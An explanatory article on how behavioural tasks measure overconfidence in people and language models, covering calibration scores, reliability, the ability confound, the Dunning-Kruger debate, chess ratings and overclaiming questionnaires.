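# How well behavioural tasks measure overconfidence in AI systems

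## What overconfidence is and what a valid measure of it must show

Overconfidence is having more confidence than one's accuracy or ability warrants. Writers on judgement have blamed it for wars, strikes, lawsuits, failed businesses and stock-market bubbles. Researchers now look for it in AI systems too, mainly language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers usually give respondents a task, record how sure they seem to be, and compare that with how well they did, rather than asking them outright whether they are overconfident.

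Suppose a person answers ten quiz questions, estimates that 8 of her answers are right, and in fact gets 5 right. She overestimated her score on this quiz by three, but we can't conclude from these two numbers that she is generally overconfident, thinks she is better than other people, or will take on work she cannot do. She may think everyone else got 9. The quiz may have been unusually hard, and people tend to overestimate their scores on hard items and underestimate them on easy ones (the hard-easy effect). She may guess too low next week. Her estimate alone can't establish overconfidence either, since someone who estimates 8 and scores 8 is just as confident and is right.

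### Three forms of overconfidence

Researchers have used the word "overconfidence" for three different errors, so even the small conclusion needs a more exact term. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates the three.

Overestimation is believing one's own score to be higher than it is:

$$\text{overestimation} = \text{estimated score} - \text{actual score}$$

For the quiz-taker this difference score is 8 − 5 = 3. A negative result would mean underestimation.

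Overplacement is believing one's standing relative to others to be higher than it is. It takes four numbers:

$$\text{overplacement} = (\text{own estimate} - \text{estimated average}) - (\text{own score} - \text{actual average})$$

The first bracket is how far above the others the respondent thinks she is, and the second is how far above them she really is. The subtraction matters because some people who think they are better than average are right. Suppose the quiz-taker guesses that the average score was 6, and it was 4. Her overplacement is (8 − 6) − (5 − 4) = 1. If she had guessed an average of 9, her overplacement would be (8 − 9) − (5 − 4) = −2, so she would be placing herself too low while still overestimating her score by three. In their own experiment, Moore and Healy used one randomly chosen earlier participant instead of the average, partly because an average varies less than a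 single person's score, and this affects how uncertain a respondent should be about it.

Overprecision is being too certain that a belief or estimate is correct. The usual method is to ask for a number, such as the length of the Nile, together with a range that the respondent is 90% sure contains it. Over many such questions, nine ranges in ten should contain the true value, so one simple score is

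$$\text{overprecision} = \text{stated coverage} - \text{share of ranges that contain the truth}$$

According to Moore and Healy, people's 90% ranges contain the answer less than half the time, a gap of more than 40 percentage points. A researcher can also ask people to give a probability for each possible score from 0 to 10 and check whether the distribution is narrower than the facts justify. Both methods need many judgements, because even a perfectly calibrated person's 90% ranges miss the answer one time in ten. If the quiz-taker had been 90% sure of scoring between 7 and 9, her score of 5 would be weak evidence of overconfidence.

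Overprecision can occur with either overestimation or underestimation. A student who is certain she failed an exam she passed is overprecise, but she has underestimated her performance. Researchers can't separate overprecision from overestimation when they ask about one item at a time. If a respondent is asked whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and how likely her answer is to be right, being too sure means both overestimating her chance of success and being too certain of her knowledge, which are the same error here. Moore and Healy count roughly 74% of the studies of overestimation as using this item-by-item method, so much of the literature on "overestimation" doesn't show which of the two was found. The same limit applies to much of the work on language models, and Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) acknowledge it for their own measure in *Confidence Calibration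 in Large Language Models*.

### Calibration and its two scores

Item-by-item confidence is still useful because it allows a finer comparison than one total estimate. Calibration is the match between confidence and the share of answers at that confidence that are correct. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives the example of a weather forecast. If the forecast is well calibrated, it should rain on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Perfect calibration requires this match at every level of confidence.

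The simplest summary is mean confidence minus accuracy. It has a sign, positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence. The other common summary is expected calibration error, or ECE, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) set out for classifiers. The researcher sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, drops the sign, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its number of answers:

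$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\,\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\,\right|$$

Here $M$ is the number of bins, $n_m$ the number of answers in bin $m$, and $N$ the number of answers altogether.

Suppose a respondent answers 100 questions and uses only two levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
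| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% | +15 points |
| 60% | 40 | 26 | 65% | −5 points |
| All | 100 | 71 | 71% | +7 points |

Mean confidence is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60 = 78%, and accuracy is 71%, so signed overconfidence is 7 points. The calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points. The figures differ because the respondent was underconfident on the 40 answers given at 60% confidence. Those answers subtract 2 points from the signed figure (9 − 2 = 7) but add 2 points to the calibration error (9 + 2 = 11).

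Overconfidence on some answers can fully offset underconfidence on others. If a respondent gives half its answers at 90% confidence and half at 50%, and 70% of each half are right, signed overconfidence is zero but the calibration error is 20 points. The respondent is badly calibrated without being overconfident overall. A calibration error alone therefore cannot establish overconfidence. An error of 11 points could come from a respondent that was underconfident on every question, which is why Michael and colleagues report the signed measure beside the calibration error.

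ECE has two further weaknesses for comparing respondents. The first is that it depends on how answers are binned. Putting all 100 answers of the example into a single bin lowers the error from 11 points to 7 without changing any answer. Pavlovic calculates an error of about 0.10 for nine predictions in five bins; with ten bins, the error is about 0.18 if values on a border go to the lower bin. The second weakness is that a respondent can have a low error while knowing little. In another of Pavlovic's examples, seven of ten pictures show a cat, and a program that labels every picture "cat" with 70% confidence has a calibration error of zero, even though it cannot tell a cat from a toad.

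### What a task has to show

All these scores come from behavioural tasks, in which researchers infer overconfidence from responses or choices without asking about it directly. In a structured assessment, such as a personality questionnaire with items like "I am usually right", the researcher gives every respondent the same items in the same form and scores them the same way. An ability measure is an objective score of performance, such as test accuracy or a chess rating. The quiz-taker's score of 5 is an ability measure, and her 3 points of overestimation come from a behavioural task that includes this measure.

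Whether those 3 points mean anything beyond the quiz depends on validity. In psychology this is a property of an interpretation. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, describes it as an argument from accumulated evidence that a score may be read in a particular way. "She overestimated on this quiz" needs almost no such argument. "She has a tendency to overestimate" needs a good deal, because a disposition has to persist across tasks, occasions and methods of measurement. (Psychologists dispute whether people have one at all, though *Individual Differences in Overconfidence* claims a stable common core.)

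A measure must first be reliable, meaning that it ranks the same respondents consistently. Test-retest reliability is agreement between two occasions, parallel-forms reliability is agreement between equivalent versions of the test, and internal consistency is agreement among the items of one test. If the quiz-taker overestimates more than most people today and less than most next month, the task has not measured anything lasting about her. Lin gives 0.70 to 0.90 as the common range for established questionnaires, where 1 is perfect consistency. High reliability is not enough, however. In Lin's comparison, a clinical thermometer in boiling water gives the same maximum reading every time, but that reading does not show how hot the water is.

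Convergent validity is agreement between different measures of the same thing. If a quiz, a memory test and a questionnaire all measure overconfidence as their designers intend, people who overestimate their performance on the quiz should also overestimate it on the memory test and score high on the questionnaire. Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods differ, because two tasks that both ask for percentages may agree only because some people tend to give high percentages.

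A measure has discriminant validity if it correlates only weakly with measures of different things. If an overconfidence score rises and falls with cheerfulness, or with a habit of agreeing with questionnaire items whatever their content, it is at least partly measuring those traits. Beyond these correlations between test scores, the measure should also predict other behaviour. If a task detects a tendency to overrate one's chances, high scorers should, for example, bet more than their record supports or enter contests that they go on to lose.

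Independence from ability is in one way a special case of discriminant validity, but it needs its own check because every overconfidence score involves a comparison with performance. Weaker performers might really be more overconfident, in which case a good measure would correlate with ability. But a measure must not vary with ability when overconfidence itself stays the same. This fault is called the ability confound.

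Researchers judge most of these requirements by correlations, and unreliable measures cannot correlate highly. Random error in either measure weakens the correlation between them. If the errors in the two are unrelated, the ceiling is

$$|r_{xy}| \le \sqrt{r_{xx}\, r_{yy}}$$

where $r_{xy}$ is the expected correlation between measures $x$ and $y$, and $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are their reliabilities. Lin gives the case of a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.40 and a perfectly reliable criterion, where the ceiling is √0.40, or about 0.63. If the second measure has a reliability of 0.80, the ceiling drops to √0.32, about 0.57. With two tasks at 0.25 each it is 0.25.

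A weak correlation with an overconfidence task is therefore hard to interpret unless the reliabilities have been reported. If two overconfidence tasks are both reliable, a correlation of 0.2 between them suggests that they measure mostly different things. If both have reliabilities of 0.25, that same correlation is close to the highest value possible, and the underlying tendencies might be nearly identical. Low reliability also makes discriminant validity too easy to claim, because a task that yields mostly noise will correlate weakly with everything, including ability.

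### Language models as respondents

A language model is a program that takes text and computes a probability for each token that might come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. To answer a prompt, which is the text a user or researcher supplies, the system picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how it picks. At zero the system always takes the most probable token, and at higher values it sometimes takes others, so the same prompt can yield different answers. The model first learns to predict text by training on large collections of it. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, often by rewarding the kinds of response that human raters prefer, and can change both the content of the answers and how confident they sound.

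Researchers can give such a system the tasks described above because they require only an answer and then a number, a range or a choice, all of which a model can produce as text. Michael and colleagues, for instance, prompted models to pick an answer to a multiple-choice question and to assign each option a probability between 0 and 1. The probability assigned to the chosen option is the model's stated confidence. Researchers can then subtract accuracy from average stated confidence, as they would for a student, without taking a view on whether the model feels sure of anything.

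Unlike people, models also provide token probabilities. If the answer must be a letter, a researcher can read off the probability of each letter and rescale them to sum to one. With raw probabilities of 0.60 for A, 0.15 for B, 0.03 for C and 0.02 for D, the rescaled value for A is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. This value reflects how likely the token is to come next, which need not be how likely the answer is to be true, though some researchers treat it as the model's confidence. Michael and colleagues encountered this difference when they had models reason in writing before answering. Once the written reasoning contains "the answer should be C", the letter C becomes a very likely continuation, whatever the quality of the reasoning.

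Evidence for what a task's score means in people does not carry over to a model just because the model can complete the task. Lin argues that changing who answers a questionnaire changes what a score could mean, so a scale that is well supported in people starts with no evidence in models. Reliability also needs rethinking. At temperature zero, a model repeats itself almost perfectly, so its test-retest reliability is high. That result may not represent the model in ordinary use, where the temperature is usually higher. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning is a harder and more informative check.

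In human research, a correlation is calculated across people, often hundreds of them. For AI systems, a correlation between two overconfidence tasks has to be calculated across different models, because all the answers from one model come from the same trained network and so count as one respondent. Michael and colleagues tested eleven models. With eleven respondents, an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with true values from about −0.1 to 0.85. Even that range assumes that the models are independent, which models from the same company are unlikely to be.

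## Confidence ratings on tests, and the confound with ability

The oldest behavioural task for overconfidence is a test that also asks people how confident they are. The difference score, which compares their confidence with their performance, depends heavily on how hard the test is and how able they are, and neither of these is about how they judge themselves.

### Hard quizzes and easy quizzes

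An experiment by Moore and Healy shows the effect of difficulty. Their 82 participants each took 18 ten-question trivia quizzes, with an easy, a medium and a hard quiz on each of six topics. Before every quiz, a participant divided 100% probability among the eleven possible scores from 0 to 10, once for her own score and once for that of a randomly chosen earlier participant. She did this again after taking the quiz but before seeing any answers. Then she graded her own quiz, revised her guess about the other person and learned both scores. Her estimated score is the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probabilities she gave them, so 50% on a score of 6 and 50% on a score of 8 makes an estimate of 7.

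Participants earned money for good predictions as well as for good scores. If $p_k$ is the probability a participant gave to score $k$, and $s$ is the score that occurred, the prediction paid, in dollars,

$$1 + 2p_s - \sum_k p_k^2$$

People who reported complete certainty earned two dollars if they were right and nothing if they were wrong. Under this rule they maximised their expected earnings by reporting what they believed, so boasting is an unlikely explanation for their errors, though the stakes were small.

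The averages after participants had taken the quizzes were as follows.

| Quizzes | Actual score | Estimated score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

The overestimation column shows the hard-easy effect, while overplacement shows the opposite pattern. On the hard quizzes, participants overestimated their own scores but thought they had done worse than other people.

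Moore and Healy explain both results by people's imperfect knowledge of their own scores. Before the quizzes, participants expected to score 5.36 on average. After a quiz, a participant has only an imperfect impression of how she did, because she can't be sure which of her guesses were right. Her best estimate lies between her earlier expectation and this impression, and the less she trusts the impression, the closer the estimate is to the expectation. Suppose she expected 5, and gives that expectation a weight of 0.1 and her impression 0.9. If she scored 1, her impression will on average be 1, so her estimate will on average be 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. If she scored 9, her estimate will on average be 8.6. She therefore tends to overestimate her score on the hard quiz and underestimate it on the easy one, even if she has no wish to flatter herself.

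She knows even less about other people, so she relies on her own score to guess how easy the quiz was. The model treats each score as the sum of two parts, the general easiness of the quiz and the person's own luck or skill. If she knows that she scored $x$, her expectation for someone else is

$$\alpha\, m + (1-\alpha)\,x, \qquad \alpha = \frac{v_L}{v_S + v_L}$$

where $m$ is the score she expected before the quiz, $v_S$ is how much she thinks quizzes vary in easiness, and $v_L$ is how much she thinks people vary in luck and skill. If $v_S$ and $v_L$ are equal, $\alpha$ is one half. With $m = 5$, a score of 9 leads her to expect 7 from the other person, and a score of 1 leads her to expect 3. She therefore believes she won on the easy quiz and lost on the hard one, even if everybody got the same score. Moore and Healy don't claim that people do this arithmetic. Their predictions require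 only that judgements fall somewhere between the old expectation and the new evidence.

The same pattern can come from regression to the mean. When two quantities correlate imperfectly, cases that are extreme on one are, on average, less extreme on the other. Krueger and Heck (2021), in *The End of Overconfidence*, simulated 5,000 cases, each with a true score, an estimate of that score and an estimate of the average person's score. All three averaged 50, so there was no overall bias. Self-estimates correlated 0.55 with true scores, and estimates of others only 0.2. Overestimation and overplacement correlated +0.25 across cases, but −0.98 once Krueger and Heck averaged the estimates at each level of true score. In Moore and Healy's real data, the correlation was also positive within quizzes (+0.29 on average) and negative across the 18 quizzes (−0.64). Anyone who claims that overestimation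 and overplacement "go together" therefore needs to specify whether they are comparing people or tests.

The limits of the scale add to the effect, because nobody can estimate a score below 0 or above 10. The average score on the hard quizzes was 0.71, which left little room to underestimate. A researcher can therefore produce overestimation by writing a hard quiz, and Moore and Healy note that studies reporting overestimation have tended to use difficult material. Overestimation scores from different tests are comparable only if the tests are about equally hard, for language models as well as for people.

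### How consistent the scores are

Overprecision did not reverse with difficulty. For each participant, Moore and Healy took the range of scores whose stated probability came closest to 90%. Participants were 90.5% confident in these ranges on average, but the ranges contained the true score 73.1% of the time. The gap did depend on knowledge, as the ranges contained the true score 55.1% of the time before a quiz and 85.6% after it. Krueger and Heck expect regression to affect overprecision too, which should make people's 50% ranges too wide. However, Moore and Healy repeated their test with ranges of 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% and still found overprecision.

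The reliabilities for this experiment, which were reported later and not in the 2008 article, are 0.95 for overprecision, 0.21 for overestimation and 0.29 for overplacement. These are values of Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency that rises with both the number of items and the agreement among them. If each value is based on all 18 quizzes, the average correlation between a person's overestimation on one quiz and on another is only about 0.01. For overprecision, it is about 0.5.

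The high figure needs some caution because it measures how certain people were about scores, and a person may spread her probabilities narrowly every time out of habit, whether or not her certainty is justified. The low figure may also understate how consistent people are. Participants who gave wide ranges for their own scores underestimated more on easy quizzes and overestimated more on hard ones, with correlations of 0.45 and 0.47. If the same people tend to be unsure throughout, their consistent errors cancel out when a researcher adds up the quizzes. *Individual Differences in Overconfidence* notes that correlations between single measures are usually modest, and finds its common core by analysing many measures together.

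Overestimation and overplacement correlated 0.29 within a quiz, although by the ceiling formula given earlier, measures with reliabilities of 0.21 and 0.29 should not correlate above about 0.25. The formula assumes unrelated errors, but the errors here are related because both scores add the participant's estimate of her own performance and subtract her actual score. One unlucky quiz therefore raises both. The correlation is poor evidence of convergent validity, and Moore and Healy describe it as trivial.

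Moore and Healy also measured personality, narcissism, gender and cognitive ability, and found no significant correlation between any of these and any form of overconfidence. With 82 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.22 to be significant. Suppose narcissism truly correlated 0.5 with a tendency to overestimate, the narcissism questionnaire had a reliability of 0.80, and the measure of overestimation had a reliability of 0.21. The expected correlation would be about 0.2, which would probably not have reached significance.

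### Why the difference score falls as ability rises

Difficulty can be held constant by giving everyone the same test. Ability is harder to remove, because the score for ability is part of the score for overconfidence. Let $C$ be a person's estimate of her score and $A$ her actual score. Overestimation is $C - A$, and its covariance with the actual score (how far the two rise and fall together across people) is

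$$\text{cov}(C - A,\ A) = \text{cov}(C, A) - \text{cov}(A, A) = \text{cov}(C, A) - \text{var}(A)$$

This is negative unless estimates rise by at least one point, on average, for every extra point of actual score. People rarely know their own performance that well. Writing $r$ for the correlation between estimate and score, and $s_C$ and $s_A$ for their standard deviations, the correlation between overestimation and score is

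$$\frac{r\,s_C - s_A}{\sqrt{s_C^2 + s_A^2 - 2r\,s_C\,s_A}}$$

If the two standard deviations are equal, this reduces to $-\sqrt{(1-r)/2}$, where $r$ is the correlation between estimate and score. The result is −0.71 when $r$ is 0, −0.57 when $r$ is 0.35, and −0.32 even when $r$ is 0.8.

The confound can be stronger in real data than in the textbook case, because people's confidence often varies less than their accuracy. *Thinking without knowing*, a study of unjustified confidence about blackjack strategy, gave 118 participants a knowledge test, on which they averaged 80.1% confidence and 62.0% accuracy. The standard deviations were 7.37 for confidence and 9.50 for accuracy, and the correlation between the two was 0.30. These figures imply that overconfidence correlates −0.72 with accuracy but only about +0.45 with confidence, so ranking these participants by overconfidence would mostly rank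 them by how little they knew.

A negative correlation between score and overestimation becomes a problem when a researcher concludes from it that low and high scorers judge themselves differently. Suppose nobody taking a quiz has any idea how she did, and everyone guesses 6. Someone who scored 3 has overestimated by three points, and someone who scored 9 has underestimated by three. Both errors are real, but the two people judged themselves in the same way and differed only in their knowledge of trivia.

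The confound also affects anything that correlates with ability. In the example where estimate and score correlate 0.35 and vary equally, a personality trait that is unrelated to confidence but correlates 0.40 with test scores will correlate about −0.35 with overestimation. A researcher might report that people with this trait are more modest, when they are as confident as everybody else and know more. *Widely-Used Measures of Overconfidence Are Confounded With Ability* (Spiller, 2023) examines this problem and suggests that it may explain some of the contradictory findings about which traits go with overconfidence. Studies whose tests correlate differently with ability would then reach different conclusions about the same trait.

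Luck in test scores is another source of error. *Does Overconfidence Really Confer Adaptive Benefits to Children's Learning?* first replicated a finding that highly overconfident children aged 6 to 8 maintained their performance better during a memory task than less overconfident children. The researchers attributed the pattern to how participants were selected and to regression to the mean. Children whose estimates far exceed their scores tend to have had an unusually bad first try, so they are likely to do better next time regardless of their confidence.

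### The Dunning-Kruger dispute

The most famous finding from this kind of task is the Dunning-Kruger effect. In 1999 Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that people who did badly on tests of skill overrated themselves the most. They argued that people who lack a skill also lack the knowledge needed to notice that they lack it. They sorted participants into four groups by test score, then charted each group's average percentile beside the percentile its members thought they had reached.

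In *Overconfidence in ability to discern cancer misinformation*, the lowest-scoring quarter of respondents placed themselves at the 60th percentile on average, about the same as the second and third quarters. The chart had the classic Dunning-Kruger shape, even though the median respondent slightly underestimated their score, by one correct answer.

Critics object that the same shape appears in random data. A post on the blog Economics from the Top Down (2022) argues that the effect amounts to autocorrelation, the correlation of a variable with itself, because the test score helps determine both quantities the chart compares. If everyone picks a percentile at random and the picks average 50, the lowest quarter, whose true average is the 12.5th percentile, will overplace itself by 37.5 points on average, and the highest quarter will underplace itself by the same amount. If people also tend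 to place themselves a little above average, so that the picks average 60, the errors become +47.5 and −27.5. The lowest scorers then appear to misjudge their rank much more than the highest scorers, even though everyone picked in the same way.

A more careful version of the objection concerns luck. *Estimating the Relationship between Skill and Overconfidence* points out that measurement error alone can produce a negative relationship between performance and overestimation, even where skill and overconfidence are unrelated. If people knew their true ability exactly and took a test with a reliability of 0.70, their only errors would come from luck on the day, but their overestimation would still correlate −√0.30, or −0.55, with their test scores. This is close to the −0.57 of the earlier example, in which the group had rather little self-knowledge, so the correlation barely distinguishes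 the two groups.

Defenders have a good reply to the cruder objection that random answers produce the same pattern. People would answer randomly if they had no idea how they compared with others, so the resemblance doesn't show that they judge themselves accurately. The algebra doesn't guarantee the pattern either, because there would be no gap to plot if everyone knew their own score. Someone at the 12th percentile who believes she is at the 60th is badly wrong, even if a simulation can reproduce the pattern. Defenders also cite a meta-analysis which found that poor performers were too optimistic because they failed to notice their own errors, not because they misjudged their peers.

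This reply does not support the stronger claim that unskilled people are worse at judging themselves than skilled people are. If everyone shares the same vague belief that they are somewhat above average, low scorers will make the largest overestimates even if they are no worse at judging themselves. To support the stronger claim, a study has to show that low scorers' judgements are worse in a way that this shared belief and luck in the test don't predict.

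A paper in *Psychological Review*, announced in the University of Bath's *New research turns the Dunning-Kruger effect on its head*, instead reports that high-ability people tend to be the most overconfident once the statistics are corrected. The estimated relationship between ability and overconfidence can therefore change sign depending on the correction used, so the choice of correction needs as much scrutiny as the original chart.

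### What the corrections leave behind

The most common correction controls for test performance. *Thinking without knowing* does this with a semi-partial correlation, which relates an outcome, such as risky betting, only to the part of confidence that accuracy doesn't predict. The same idea can be used to give each person a residual score, which is their confidence minus the average confidence of people with the same accuracy. By construction, residual scores are uncorrelated with measured performance.

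In the blackjack data, confidence rises by about 0.23 percentage points for each extra point of accuracy. A participant who is 52% accurate and 77.8% confident therefore has a residual of zero, as does one who is 72% accurate and 82.4% confident, although their plain overconfidence scores are 25.8 and 10.4 points. The residual better shows whether someone is unusually confident for their level of knowledge. But it doesn't show whether their confidence exceeds their accuracy, so it isn't a measure of overconfidence as defined here. Residuals average zero in every sample, so many participants would get a negative score even though 114 of the 118 were overconfident.

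Controlling for test scores can also mislead when the test is noisy, as a short test can be. If the people in the earlier example, who know their true ability exactly, take a test with a reliability of 0.70, controlling for their scores removes only part of the effect of ability. The rest stays in the residual, which would correlate about +0.55 with true ability. The correction therefore makes the more able people look overconfident, whereas the plain difference score made the low scorers look overconfident, even though nobody in the group misjudges their own ability.

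Researchers can keep luck from entering both sides of the comparison by calculating overestimation on one test and measuring ability on another. *Estimating the Relationship between Skill and Overconfidence* proposes a related method that uses an instrumental variable, an outside quantity that helps isolate the part of performance due to skill. Using two tests works only if they measure the same ability and their errors are independent. It also doesn't remove the main confound, because the overestimation score still subtracts ability. In the example with a correlation of 0.35, suppose both tests have a reliability of 0.70 and people's estimates don't reflect their luck on the day. Measuring ability on the second test then weakens the correlation between overestimation and ability from −0.57 to −0.31. The remaining correlation reflects how little people know about their own ability, and more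 testing won't remove it.

Researchers who study metacognition, people's knowledge of their own thinking, face the same difficulty. According to Rahnev (2025), they widely accept that a measure should be independent of "nuisance variables", of which task performance has received the most attention. A more drastic solution is to remove ability from the task, as *Is Overconfidence a Trait?* does by using tasks on which performance is ostensibly random.

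### Chess players and their ratings

Another way to check the test results is to study people who already have a good measure of their ability from outside the task. *Unskilled and optimistic* notes that participants in studies of the Dunning-Kruger effect have usually judged themselves without an objective record of their own or their peers' performance, so their errors might come only from missing information.

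Tournament chess players have such a record. Their Elo ratings rise when they do better than expected against rated opponents and fall when they do worse, and the ratings are public. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* combines a preregistered survey experiment with a replication, covering 3,388 rated players from 22 countries with an average of 18.8 years of tournament experience. On average they put their ability 89 Elo points above their ratings. Under the standard Elo formula, a player with an 89-point advantage expects

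$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-89/400}} \approx 0.63$$

of the points in a match. Such a player claims to be able to beat an equally rated opponent by about five points to three, which the study describes as nearly 2 to 1. Because an Elo rating is a position relative to other players, this is closer to overplacement than to overestimation of a test score.

A rating can lag behind improvement, especially when players are young, and the youngest in this sample was five, so some of these players may have been right. But a year later, only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the rating they claimed. This is strong evidence that lag doesn't fully explain the gap between claimed and actual ratings, though the test is strict, because a player who claimed 89 extra points and gained 80 would count as a failure. The test also depends on players having entered enough tournaments for their ratings to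 change.

Luck is a less promising explanation for the average gap. A player in a bad run may reasonably think her rating is too low, but others will be in good runs, and these errors should roughly cancel across a large group. Players also can't all be underrated relative to one another. However, the players who answered the survey could be underrated as a group, or they could have taken "ability" to mean how well they play on a good day rather than the results they should expect.

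Low-rated players overestimated themselves the most, and top-rated players were well calibrated. This pattern resembles the Dunning-Kruger effect, with a much better measure of skill, but the rating is used both to group players and to calculate how far they overestimate themselves, just as the test score is in the quiz studies. Players whose ratings are temporarily low will tend to fall into the low-rated group and show large gaps, which makes the difference between weak and strong players harder to interpret than the 89-point average. However, regression to the mean alone would make the strongest players underrate themselves about as much as the weakest overrate themselves, and the strongest players in this study did not.

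## Claiming to know things that do not exist

The difference score mixes ability with overconfidence because it subtracts one from the other. An overclaiming test is designed to separate the two by asking respondents how familiar they are with a list of people, events and terms, some of which the researchers invented. A claim to know an invented item is false no matter how much the respondent knows about other things.

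The idea goes back to a 1972 consumer survey in which Phillips and Clancy asked people about items that did not exist. In *The Over-Claiming Technique*, Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003) turned it into a standard questionnaire of 150 items in ten categories, including historical names, books and poems, and the physical sciences. Respondents rate each item from 0 (never heard of it) to 6 (know it very well). Each category has 12 real items and three invented ones, which psychologists call foils. The science items include "photon" and "plate tectonics" alongside the foils "cholarine", "ultra-lipid" and "plates of parallax".

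### Separating knowledge from willingness to claim it

The simplest score would be the number of foils a person claims to know. Paulhus and colleagues rejected this score because people who claim more foils often claim more real items too, so the count partly reflects honest reports of knowledge. They instead used signal detection theory, a method for analysing judgements about whether something is present. It assumes that every item feels somewhat familiar to the respondent, with real items usually feeling more so, and that she claims to know an item when its familiarity passes a threshold.

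The calculation needs two proportions, the share of real items she claims to know (the hit rate, $H$) and the share of foils she claims to know (the false-alarm rate, $F$). The usual formulas, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies to language models' decisions about when to act, are

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Suppose a respondent claims 80% of the real items and 30% of the foils. Then $z(H)$ is 0.842 and $z(F)$ is −0.524, which gives

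$$d' = 0.842 + 0.524 = 1.37, \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}(0.842 - 0.524) = -0.16$$

The first number, sensitivity, measures knowledge by how well she tells real items from foils. The second, response bias, measures overclaiming, and a negative value means she needs little familiarity before she claims to know something. Paulhus and colleagues reverse its sign so that higher scores mean more overclaiming, which makes hers +0.16. They also calculate both numbers six times, moving the line between "unfamiliar" and "familiar" up the rating scale, and average the results.

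A second respondent claims to know 50% of the real items and 10% of the foils. Her sensitivity is 1.28, nearly the same as the first respondent's, but her overclaiming score is −0.64. The two know about the same amount, but the second is far more reluctant to claim knowledge.

The overclaiming score from these formulas can still depend on ability. Suppose a third respondent claims 30% of the foils, like the first, but recognises 97% of the real items. Her overclaiming score is 0.68 instead of 0.16, although she has made no more false claims. The score is higher because $c$ measures her threshold from the midpoint between foils and real items, and that midpoint rises as the real items become more familiar to her. Among 137 students, Paulhus and colleagues found a correlation of 0.21 between the overclaiming and sensitivity scores, and they advise controlling for sensitivity before using the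 overclaiming score for prediction. As with test scores, this control removes the effect of ability only to the extent that the test measures ability reliably.

An overclaiming score of zero also does not mean that a person claims exactly what they know. When Paulhus and colleagues counted any rating above 0 as a claim, the students claimed 44% of the real items and 25% of the foils, which did not exist. These averages give an overclaiming score of about −0.41, which suggests caution despite the false claims. The score can show that one person overclaims more than another, but only the false claims are direct evidence that anyone claims more than they know.

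### What the scores go with

The knowledge score predicted the 137 students' results on an IQ test well, with a standardised coefficient of 0.52, which can be read roughly like a correlation. The overclaiming score also predicted them, but less strongly, at 0.17, so it was nearly but not completely separate from ability.

With knowledge held constant, students who overclaimed also scored higher on a narcissism questionnaire and on a scale of self-deceptive enhancement, which is meant to detect flattering beliefs that people sincerely hold about themselves. Members of their small discussion groups, which had met for seven weeks, were more likely to say that they bragged and were egotistical (coefficient 0.35). This is the most persuasive result because a student's style of answering might explain agreement between two questionnaires that the student filled in, but it can't explain ratings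 by other people.

Later results were much less favourable. Ludeke and Makransky, in *Does the Over-Claiming Questionnaire measure over-claiming?*, compared 704 adults' descriptions of their personality and ability with peer reports and a cognitive test, and found minimal support for overclaiming as a sign that people misrepresent themselves. Keller, Bieleke and colleagues (2021), in *Overclaiming is not related to dark triad personality traits*, found that overclaiming was not related to the "dark triad", which includes narcissism, or to willingness to take risks. An anonymous online survey of 798 students at a German university reversed part of the original pattern.

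| Measure | Canadian students (137) | German students (798) |
|---|---|---|
| Narcissism | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Self-deceptive enhancement | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Impression management | −0.15 | 0.35 |
| Ability | 0.17 (IQ test) | 0.38 (general knowledge) |

Impression management means deliberately presenting a flattering picture of oneself to others. In the Canadian sample it had no significant relation to overclaiming, which Paulhus and colleagues took as a sign that overclaimers believe their own claims. In the German sample, overclaiming was linked to impression management but no longer to the other scale. The two columns are not strictly comparable, because the Canadian figures control for knowledge and the German ones are plain correlations, which Paulhus and colleagues warn tend to be too low. But that difference is unlikely to explain why the pattern reversed.

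The German students also answered 30 general-knowledge questions and gave a percentage for their confidence in each answer, so their overclaiming can be compared directly with the difference score. Overclaiming correlated 0.26 with overconfidence, which means the two share about 7% of their variance. A factor analysis, which looks for common sources behind many scores, found none that linked overclaiming, overconfidence and the scales of socially desirable responding. The survey gave no reliabilities for overclaiming or overconfidence, so their underlying relation could be stronger than 0.26. Instability is probably not the main problem with overclaiming scores, since they correlated 0.80 over eight weeks in a pilot study of 44 students.

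Paulhus and colleagues avoided calling their score overconfidence because researchers on judgement already used that word for overestimating one's chance of being right. The two kinds of task require different answers, since a respondent who says she has vaguely heard of cholarine has not said how sure she is.

### Why people claim to recognise foils

*What does overclaiming represent?* (Dunlop, Bourdage and colleagues, 2019) lists four proposed explanations for overclaiming: unconscious self-enhancement, deliberate impression management, careless responding and actual knowledge of the subject. False memory is another possibility. These explanations lead to different predictions, and experiments have tested some of the explanations.

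If people overclaim to impress others, they should do it less when they risk embarrassment and more when they have a reason to look good. Paulhus and colleagues found both effects. In a study of 239 students, those warned that some items did not exist overclaimed less. In another, 76 students completed one version honestly and a second while trying to make the best impression they could, and their overclaiming scores were much higher on the second. People therefore have some control over what they claim. The wish to impress probably does not explain all overclaiming, however, because students still claimed to know nonexistent items when they answered anonymously, knew that such items were included and had been told to be honest.

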